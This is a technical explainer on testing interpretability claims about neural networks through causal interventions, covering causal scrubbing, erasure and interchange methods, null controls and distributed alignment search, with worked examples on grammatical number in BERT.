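With *v* = *b* and α = 4, the result is identical to the interchange above. The same push on a plural state gives a coordinate of 10, far beyond anything a prompt produces. Success therefore shows only that a push of this size can change the output. Failure is weak evidence against the claim unless the researcher fixed α beforehand, because they can always try a larger value. The natural gap between singular and plural, here 4, is a sensible choice for α.

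### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing applies the opposite interchange to a whole network. It begins with a hypothesis written as a small graph of computations, each paired with a part of the network. The algorithm works backwards from the output and replaces the value of each part that supposedly carries a variable with that part's value on a random prompt where the variable is the same. It replaces anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value on any random prompt. The algorithm repeats this for the inputs of each part. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still show the behaviour.

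For the number claim, the base might be "The key to the cabinets". A researcher could replace its coordinate along *b* with the one from "The author", and the rest of its state with that from "The trees near the house". The model should still prefer "is" about as strongly as before.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They measured recovered performance on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of their hypothesis recovered 88% and 84%, but the full version recovered 72%. The full version made more specific claims, so it permitted more replacements, and a single run could combine up to 51 inputs. They also tested a standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by looking up what followed the current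 token earlier. The simple version of this account recovered 35%, and a version that included several additional paths through the network recovered 86%.

A high causal scrubbing score doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is correct. The method can't separate two variables that always agree in the data, such as subject number and nearest-noun number on prompts like "The author". The score may also rise when a hypothesis leaves out a component that suppresses the behaviour on the tested prompts, because causal scrubbing then scrambles that component.

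Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Few people built on the method. Shlegeris thinks this is partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that they are in fact bad. Another commenter replied that explanations of some toy models had held up quite well. For a claim about one variable at one site, the opposite interchange gives much of the benefit with far less work.

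### Amnesic probing

Erasure tests of this kind go back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from BERT's final-layer states, and repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited states to BERT's output step and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

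Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, took out 264 of the 768 dimensions and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, but erasing them left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged at 94.2%, so the model apparently did not use this information at that layer.

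The result for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, shows that erasure can remove too much. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but the procedure had removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random left accuracy at 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output step. Accuracy then recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so the erasure must have destroyed other useful information too.

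### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure this kind of damage directly. They evaluate edits by completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the intended variable, and selectivity, which is how little it changes others. They used verb agreement in BERT, with sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The edits were meant to change the subject's grammatical number without changing that of the noun just before the gap.

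They built the edits from 40% of the sentences and trained separate validation probes on another 40%. They balanced the second set so that the grammatical number of each noun was independent of the other's, since otherwise a probe for one noun could have relied on the other. On unedited final-layer states, the probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% accurate for the other noun.

Their scores use total variation distance, *d*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. For an edit that sets a new value, and for one that erases the variable, completeness is

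$$C_{\text{set}} = 1 - d(\hat p, p^*), \qquad C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,d(\hat p, u)$$

Here *p̂* is the validation probe's output after the edit, *p*\* puts all probability on the intended value, and *u* spreads it equally over the *k* possible values. If *q* and *q̂* are the probe's outputs for the other variable before and after the edit, selectivity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\hat q, q)}{\max(1-\min q,\ \max q)}$$

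The denominator is the largest change possible, so *S* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and after it the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the second noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 0.82.

These are the results at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

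| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: moves the state to the other side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based edits that alter the state until a nonlinear probe changes its answer | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP: the erasure used in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: another linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

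Every method has a strength setting. Raising it made the change more complete, but beyond some point it damaged the other variable. The balance also depended on the layer. The gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most interesting because both used the same linear probes. They differed only in the edit, since AlterRep wrote in the opposite number and INLP removed number altogether. Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure is a less reliable way to test what a model uses, but part of the gap between the two methods may come from the measurement. Erasure counts as complete when the validation probe gives singular and plural equal probability. However, that probe was trained only on states from real sentences, in which every subject has a number, so there is no strong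 reason to expect equal probabilities on a state without one. Canby and colleagues also offer this as a likely explanation. A completeness of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the number information survived.

Selectivity covers only the properties that someone trained a probe for, and here there was only one. Still, both scores take little compute, and they are especially useful for interpreting null results. If an interchange leaves the verb unchanged and the validation probe still predicts "singular", the edit failed and the claim remains untested. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same scores to compare edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m.

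### States the network never produces

An edit can be complete and selective by these measures and still produce a state unlike any natural one. The interchange above gave (4.4, 4.2, 3). If plural prompts always have a third number near 1, as the source does, the network never produces a state like this on its own, and its later layers may respond to it abnormally.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to keep interventions from producing unnatural states. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. This can happen with any convex shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates being swapped. Resampling has the same problem, because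 natural pieces can form an unnatural combination. In language models, the researchers found that adding a mean difference, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and interchanging a trained subspace all produced states further from natural states than natural states are from each other.

They also built a small network in which an unnatural state produces the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers "A" if their sum is positive. For natural A states, only the first or second unit is active. The third computes

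$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

which is zero for all four natural states. The edit adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state. Both answers change to "A", as hoped. But the first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its positive score comes entirely from the third unit. The output gives no hint that the network reached "A" by a route it never normally uses. Training a subspace to produce the desired answer can make such dormant pathways a greater danger.

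The basic check is to measure how far the edited states are from natural states with the intended value. For an edit from singular to plural, one measures the distance from each edited state to its nearest natural plural states, then does the same for plural prompts held out from the comparison set. If 95% of the held-out states lie within 1.2 of their neighbours and the edited states lie around 3 from theirs, the edit has left the natural range. Grant and colleagues also compare whole sets of states using earth mover's distance, the average distance one set would have to move to match the other. The distance between two natural sets serves as the baseline.

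A large change to the hidden state can be harmless if later layers don't use it, while a small one can activate a normally inactive unit. It therefore helps to check which later units are active only after the edit, as well as measuring distance. Grant and colleagues also suggest projecting the edited state back to the natural region. In their small network this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving that region. That conclusion seems too strong, because both edited states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of the two A states, and the network doesn't output "A" there either. The projection also removes the effect for the second B state, whose score came from a unit that natural A states also activate. A projection that lands between natural states can therefore hide a real mechanism.

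### Later layers that compensate

A second difficulty is that the rest of the network reacts to an edit. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in their amnesic probing experiments. When they erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers of BERT, with the words visible to the model, probes at later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The information had either survived in a form that linear probes missed or reached later layers from other token positions.

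McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can compensate for much of the effect of changing an earlier one. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they replaced a middle layer's output, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing an attention layer that normally adds 3 to the answer's logit would lower the final logit by only about 0.9.

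Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. These layers normally lowered the leading answer's score, and they lowered it less when there was less to counteract. Researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, causes models to develop backups, but this model was trained without it.

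Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that compensation also happens during normal processing. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written. They did not find this in GPT-2 or Phi, so a result from GPT-2 may not carry over to other models. When they strengthened a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added part of it back.

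The correction was selective. To a first approximation, a small change δ along certain directions makes the next layer add λδ, so what remains is

$$\delta + \lambda\delta = (1+\lambda)\,\delta$$

Half of the change remains when λ = −0.5, and none remains when λ = −1. In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly had λ near −1, while others had λ near 0.5 and were reinforced. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation may be why steering with sparse autoencoder features sometimes needs up to ten times a feature's largest natural value. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Such large edits also bring back the problem of unnatural states, so a researcher should measure how much of the edit is left one layer later before raising α.

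The most direct check on an erasure is to erase the backups too. To find them, one compares the edited and unedited runs on the selection set and looks for later components that contribute more towards the original verb after the edit. Then, on new prompts, one erases number from the site alone, from the suspected backups alone, and from both together. Suppose the effects are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.45 of *T*. If the parts acted independently, the joint effect would be about 0.15, so the extra 0.30 suggests that each part compensates when the other is erased. In a related case, Hao and Linzen's edit to BERT had a much larger effect when they applied it at every position than at the subject alone.

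A joint erasure also removes more of the network's state, which is likely to cause some additional damage regardless of which variable is erased, so it should be compared with an equally large erasure elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues tested components one at a time. They say that more detailed ablations of multiple components would be needed to tell whether a backup replaces only the lost logits or also the lost features.

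### The size of the edit

Two edits with the same setting can change the state by different amounts. With α = 1, adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) moves the state by 1 and adding (3, 4, 0) moves it by 5, although the vectors point the same way. Making every vector unit length fixes this for steering but not for erasure. Erasing *b* from *h* moves the state by 2, while erasing the equally long vector (0, 0, 1) moves it by 3, because *h* has a larger component in that direction. A researcher who concluded that the second direction mattered more might be seeing only the effect of a larger edit.

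Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, ran into this when comparing methods that use α differently. For a probe, α multiplies the vector they add. For a sparse autoencoder, they set the chosen feature to α times the largest feature value in that state. They therefore compared success at equal measured distances between the original and edited states. One way to write such a distance is

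$$r = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{edited}} - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The length of *h* is 3.74, so *r* is 0.53 for the erasure along *b* and 1.07 for the interchange. Copying the whole source state moves *h* by 4.5, so *r* is 1.20.

The measurement should use the state that the next layer receives. This matters with a sparse autoencoder because its reconstruction is imperfect, so decoding the features changes the state even if nobody edits them. Bhalla and colleagues point out that their edited states include this error. Running the autoencoder without an edit shows how much of the change comes from reconstruction error.

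Two edits that move the state the same distance can still differ in how extreme they are. A move of 4 along *b* is the normal gap between singular and plural, but along an axis where natural states vary by only 0.1, it would be 40 times the natural variation. It therefore helps to report the edit's size both as a fraction of the state's length and relative to the natural spread along the edited direction.

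### Matching the operation to the claim

The wording of the number claim determines which operation is appropriate and which checks matter most:

| Wording of the claim | Operation | Result against the claim | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model needs the number information along *b*" | Erase *b*, or resample its coordinate | The verb preference barely moves | Completeness at the site; probes at later layers; joint erasure of backups |
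| "Changing the coordinate along *b* is enough to change the verb" | Interchange along *b* | The effect is smaller than the claim predicts | Completeness; selectivity for the second noun; distance from natural states with the new number |
| "At this site, only *b* carries number information that affects the verb" | Interchange everything except *b* | The verb follows the source | Distance from natural states; prompts on which the two nouns differ |
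| "This circuit explains how the model chooses the verb" | Causal scrubbing | Performance falls well below normal | Prompts that separate correlated variables; a search for omitted components that hold the behaviour back |
| "Pushing along *b* makes plural verbs more likely" | Add α*b*, with α fixed beforehand | The preference for "are" doesn't rise | Measured size of the edit; how much remains one layer later; distance from natural states |

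## Controls that keep the procedure and remove the variable

Any of these operations can move the verb preference for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. A large edit disrupts later layers, and a copied state brings other properties with it. To separate such effects from the variable's own, a researcher repeats the whole procedure without the information about which prompts are singular and which are plural. The repeated version is a matched null. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, counts only the difference between the two as evidence:

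$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here *I*<sub>C</sub> is the tested intervention, *I*<sub>0</sub> is its matched null, and Δ is the effect on the output. Suppose an interchange along *b* moves *m* towards the source's verb by 0.60 of *T*, and the null moves it by 0.15. Then only 0.45 of *T* counts as evidence about number. The number claim predicted an effect of at least half of *T*, so it would pass on the raw effect and fail on the difference. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which of the two the threshold applies to. (The ratio, 0.15/0.60 or a quarter, is the nuisance share.)

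No control matches the tested intervention in everything except the variable. Eftekharizadeh's standard is to match what one can, remove the variable's identity, and then measure and report any remaining differences.

### Random directions

The easiest null to build is a random direction. One draws each entry of a vector from a normal distribution and divides the vector by its length:

$$v = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I_d)$$

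With many dimensions, *v* is almost perpendicular to *b*. The cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.036 for BERT's 768 dimensions. If pushing along *v* changes the verb as much as pushing equally far along *b*, the size of the push explains the effect.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction that makes models decline to answer with random directions. The random directions produced no clear systematic change in a single generation run, and the paper concludes that the effect comes from the direction's specific orientation. The result counts against the claim that any push of the same size would make a model abstain. But a typical random direction has little to do with anything the model computes, so this is a weak control.

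Steering along a random direction isn't always a neutral control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo towards and away from story events labelled "social". One random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. At the lower strength, steering towards social events raised their rate by about 17 points compared with no steering, and steering away lowered it by about 24. Compared with the random direction, the shifts were about 24 up and 18 down. A different random direction might have given different figures, so one draw is not enough.

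Interchanges raise another problem, which is that a random direction can produce a much smaller edit than the tested one. In the earlier example, base and source differed by 4.5 in total and by 4 along *b*. If the states had 768 numbers, they would typically differ by only 4.5 × 0.036, or about 0.16, along a random direction. The null edit would then be 25 times smaller than the tested one, which could be enough to explain why the verb stayed the same. The researcher could instead move the state by 4 along the random direction, but that may be far more than natural states vary along it. It seems best to run both versions and report the size of each edit.

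A stricter null uses random directions with the covariance of real states. The researcher subtracts the mean from each saved hidden state, multiplies each result by its own random normal number, adds them all up and scales the sum to unit length. Axes along which the states vary a lot therefore contribute more to the direction. This removes the rival explanation that *any* direction with a lot of natural variation would affect the verb. The edits can still differ in size. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, interchanges along such directions changed the state by only about a twelfth as much as interchanges along the tested direction. The random directions also haven't been through the fitting procedure that produced *b*, and that procedure might find influential directions whatever labels it receives.

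### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

To remove that last possibility, the researcher runs the same fitting procedure on scrambled labels. Suppose *b* is the average of the differences *d*<sub>i</sub> between the plural and singular states of each pair, scaled to unit length. For the null, a coin toss decides for each pair whether to swap "singular" and "plural":

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

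The researcher then scales this vector the same way as *b*. For a variable with more than two values, Eftekharizadeh gives each training example its own random relabelling and refits the direction. In one model, a null of this kind reproduced most of an effect that had exceeded the effect of covariance-matched directions.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared several nulls on one steering direction in Qwen3-14B, meant to make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They matched the directions by how much they disturbed unrelated text, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Their measure was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's next-token predictions *p* before and after the edit:

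$$\kappa = \mathbb E_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

They adjusted the strength of every direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11 on a set of neutral prompts. The tested direction then moved the preference between answers by 4.23 logits on average. For each type of null they drew 320 directions:

| Null | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that reached 4.23 | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the tested direction |
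|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight axes of greatest variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The tested direction easily outperformed the random directions, but its advantage over the shuffled ones just missed the preset significance level of 0.01 (adjusted p = 0.016).

The last column shows why the shuffled null was so hard to beat. Many shuffled directions are close to the tested direction or its opposite, and all four that reached 4.23 had cosines above 0.80. Most of the differences *d*<sub>i</sub> point roughly the same way. Random signs make them largely cancel, which leaves a short vector, but that vector still tends to lie along the same axis, and scaling makes it long again. If *u* is the tested direction, Luo and colleagues show that the cosines have a standard deviation of about

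$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where rms is the square root of the mean square. If each difference has length 5 and a component of 3 along *u*, *A* is 0.6. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the shuffled vector and its component along *u* shrink at the same rate.

For the number claim, a shuffled null can therefore have a sizeable effect even if *b* is exactly right. An interchange along a direction with cosine *c* to *b* transfers about *c*² of the change along *b*. The sign of *c* makes no difference, so the effects of different draws don't cancel. With *A* at 0.6, *c*² averages 0.36, and if the output responds proportionally, the null will reproduce about a third of the true effect.

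Luo and colleagues say this overlap doesn't invalidate the test. It does limit what a failure means, because the null is partly a weaker copy of the tested direction. They recommend publishing *A* and the distribution of cosines, which require no further runs of the model. In a later experiment, they also reversed exactly eight of every sixteen pairs, so that equal numbers of each sign cancel whatever all the differences have in common.

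Directions can outperform these controls. In that later experiment, a direction for continuing English text in French passed against all three types of null in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that steering directions for seven behaviours in four models substantially outperformed random, shuffled and KL-matched controls.

### A copied state with another value

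When an experiment copies a whole hidden state, the control can be a copy from a source with the same grammatical number as the base. If the base is "The author", copying the state from "The trees" should make the model favour "are", while copying it from "The tree" should not, although both introduce a new noun. If the shifts towards "are" are 0.70 and 0.10 of *T* respectively, 0.10 is the effect of copying in any foreign state, and the remaining 0.60 is specific to grammatical number.

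Eftekharizadeh applied this kind of control to a claim about explanations. The prompt for a multiple-choice question included a hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and the model later had to explain its answer. Copying states from the answering run into the explaining run moved the explanation's first-word probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the option named in the prompt. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189, so the first result is not evidence that the explanation uses the hint. The copied states had been put at the wrong token positions, and the disturbance was about the same whichever option they carried.

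Eftekharizadeh splits the two effects into a generic part *G* and a specific part *C*:

$$G = \tfrac12(\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}), \qquad C = \tfrac12(\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X)$$

*X* is the option named in the original prompt and *X*′ is the other one. The first experiment gave a *G* of 0.19 and a *C* of about −0.003. After Eftekharizadeh fixed the alignment with a neutral sentence of the same length, *C* was −0.0009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.011. A sham version, in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option, had a generic effect ten times as large as the corrected experiment's but still had no detectable specific effect.

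*G* can overstate the generic part of an effect when the base already has one of the two values. A perfectly specific effect would then be 0 for the source that shares the base's value and 1 for the other, so *G* and *C* would both equal one half even though none of the effect is generic. For the number claim, the effect of the same-number source is a cleaner measure of the generic part.

This control is less useful for an interchange along *b* alone. "The tree" and "The author" have nearly the same coordinate along *b*, so copying it barely changes the state and almost guarantees a small effect. The control also can't separate the value from anything that always accompanies it, such as the final *s* that distinguishes "The trees" from "The tree". That is a good reason to include nouns like "children", a plural without a final *s*, and "bus", a singular with one.

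### Networks with no relevant mechanism

Every null so far uses the trained network. A different worry is that the analysis would have given the same result on a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher chooses a statistic, such as probe accuracy or interchange intervention accuracy, and computes it on the trained network. They then create *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeat the *entire* analysis on each, including any fitting. The p-value is

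$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S_{\text{observed}}\}}{B+1}$$

where *S*<sub>b</sub> is the statistic for random network *b*. The added 1s keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any *B*. They also mean that the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be when the null uses random directions. Luo and colleagues first ran 100 draws for each type of null. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have been significant at the 0.01 level. With 320 draws, the minimum was 3/321, just under 0.01.

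*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the first, the film-review task mentioned earlier, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, which was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the majority baseline. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but the probes there gave no clear evidence of anything beyond what the input words already provide.

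The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was well above the random networks. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the later layers with geographical knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings.

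An untrained network may have a *T* close to zero, so the effect as a fraction of *T* is a poor statistic for an intervention test here. Interchange intervention accuracy avoids dividing by *T*. Resetting a few layers, rotating the hidden states at random, or using a checkpoint from early in training takes less work than randomising everything, but each tests something different. If the number direction worked just as well at a checkpoint where the model couldn't yet make verbs agree, it would be hard to argue that the model uses that direction to make them agree.

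Earlier work used similar controls. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on a real property with its accuracy on a control task, in which words are assigned labels at random. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable.

### Mechanistic unit tests

An intervention can beat every null on verb choice and still have many other effects. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes four checks for such effects. It calls them mechanistic unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code.

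The effect should persist under irrelevant rewordings, so an interchange that works on "The author" should also work on "The famous author". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found steering effects that did not persist when the answer format changed. Compared with five random directions of the same length, the steering directions had an average standardised effect of 4.94 in the original format, but about zero when the researchers reversed which letter stood for which answer. The effect should have persisted if the directions carried only the answer's meaning and changed sign if they carried only its letter, so they probably carried some of both. Comparing them with random directions in the original format alone would not have revealed this.

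The intervention should also have no effect on matched inputs where, according to the claim, the variable doesn't affect the output. English uses "can" with both singular and plural subjects, so an intervention on the subject's number shouldn't make the model less likely to write "can" where it fits. Sources that differ only in the second noun provide the same check.

A third check is whether the intervention damages other behaviour, such as verb tense or predictions on unrelated text. A fourth is to compare the proposed mechanism with simple baselines matched in scale, for instance in the number of attention heads or the size of the edit. If the claim is that a sparse autoencoder feature carries grammatical number, an obvious baseline is the difference between the average plural and average singular state. If that difference works equally well, the experiment gives no particular reason to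 prefer the feature.

The protocol still has little evidence behind it, only a controlled case study and a pilot on DistilGPT-2, a small language model. In these studies, measuring only the effect on the target behaviour missed failures involving particular words and negation. But each check is easy to justify on its own, and most only require more prompts.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* plots the trade-off as a specificity frontier, with off-target damage on the horizontal axis, the target effect on the vertical axis, and one point for each strength of the intervention. Suppose that steering along *b* moves the verb preference by 0.3 of *T* at a damage of 0.02, by 0.6 at 0.05 and by 0.7 at 0.40. Most of the effect is reached by a damage of 0.05, and the last 0.1 of *T* adds another 0.35 of damage. A second curve, for a shuffled direction, shows how much target effect the same damage produces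 without the variable. If the two curves meet at high strengths, effects of that size are no longer evidence about grammatical number. Luo and colleagues' matching by κ amounts to comparing the curves at a single level of damage.

Raj uses a similar frontier to choose the strength of steering. A strength is allowed only if, on each of three tests of general ability, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is no worse than a fixed limit:

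$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Here *L*<sub>k</sub> is that lower end for test *k*, and ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixes the allowed strength with the largest target effect and checks both the effect and the limit on new data. The share of chosen settings that passed both checks was 37.5% with a limit of 1 point, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5. Some of the fixed settings still damaged abilities outside the three tests, so a good position on the frontier accounts only for the kinds of damage the tests measure.

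### A large effect with the wrong sign

For circuits, the usual null is a random circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a candidate with circuits drawn from a reference distribution, and can make the test harder by drawing larger ones. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, uses a simple version called closure. It sets the outputs of a proposed group of attention heads to zero, does the same for five random groups of equal size, and compares the damage:

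$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{candidate}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

Xu found the candidate groups by clustering heads that tend to attend to the same inputs. In two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the groups did more harm than removing random heads. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only some of its 64 subnetworks. Clustering its heads on natural text found nothing until Xu sorted the inputs by which subnetworks they used. In one of the resulting sets, the clusters agreed with an independent classification of the heads better than in any of ten random splits of the data. The agreement was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for those splits.

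Xu then removed a group of 22 heads found in that set. The effect was 5.6 standard deviations from the random groups on inputs in the set and 12.9 on the other inputs. But removing the heads lowered the model's loss, which measures prediction error, by 0.65 on inputs in the set and by 1.25 on the others, where the proposed circuit wasn't supposed to matter. Removing random heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. Xu suggests that the heads mostly add noise to the predictions. That may be right, though setting outputs to zero is a crude intervention and Xu didn't try replacing them with their averages. Either way, the heads aren't a circuit that helps the model with inputs in the set. This result would have passed a test based only on distance from the random groups, so the claim should include the predicted sign from the start.

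The number of standard deviations between an effect and its controls is a poor guide to the effect's size. In OLMo 1B, removing one group raised the loss by 1.85, and removing another, on different text, raised it by 1.44. The first effect was 1.8 standard deviations from its controls and the second was 36, mainly because the five random groups in the second test happened to have very similar effects. With only five controls, the Monte Carlo p-value can't be lower than 1/6 in either case.

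## When the direction was trained to produce the effect

Researchers can compute a probe's direction, or the difference between average plural and singular states, without knowing how an interchange along it changes the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead adjusts a direction or subspace until interchanging it produces the output that the claim predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because earlier methods tried candidate sites one at a time and assumed that each variable had its own group of units.

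### Rotate, swap, rotate back

DAS repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the base and source states by a rotation matrix *R*, which describes the same states with a new set of axes.
2. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the source.
3. Rotate back to the original axes and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjust *R* to reduce the difference.

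The network's own weights never change. The first three steps are the subspace interchange described earlier, and with *k* = 1 they reduce to an interchange along a single direction *b*, the first row of *R*. Only the training is new. It usually minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L(R) = -\sum_{(x,s)} \log p_R(y^* \mid x, s)$$

where *y*\* is the predicted output for base *x* and source *s*, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is the probability the network gives it after the interchange.

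Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the rotation matters. The network computes "*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.94*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.34*x*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.34*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.94*x*<sub>2</sub>, and it outputs True if their sum exceeds 1.8. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output from False to True. Replacing the base's *h*<sub>1</sub> with the source's gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays False. If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are the inputs. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the output is True.

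In a small network trained to compare two pairs of shapes, DAS found subspaces with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of units reached 0.60. These accuracies come from the best of three runs on the pairs used in training, so they show how well DAS can fit the algorithm but don't measure how well the result would hold on new pairs.

In a second experiment, even a perfect score left it uncertain which variable a subspace represented. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The network had stored the two words, with no separate variable for the relation between them.

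### Why the same effect counts for less

Suppose the difference between average plural and singular states moves the verb preference by 0.6 of *T*. Nothing in the calculation of that direction made a large effect likely, so the claim could easily have failed. Getting the same effect from a trained direction is weaker evidence, and in Mayo's terms a less severe test, because the training searched a space of perhaps 768 dimensions for exactly this result. If any direction at the site can change the verb on these pairs, DAS will probably find one, whether or not the network normally uses it to represent number.

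New test pairs solve only part of this problem. They reveal a direction that works only for the nouns it was trained on, but not one that pushes *every* sentence towards the source's verb through a mechanism the network never normally uses.

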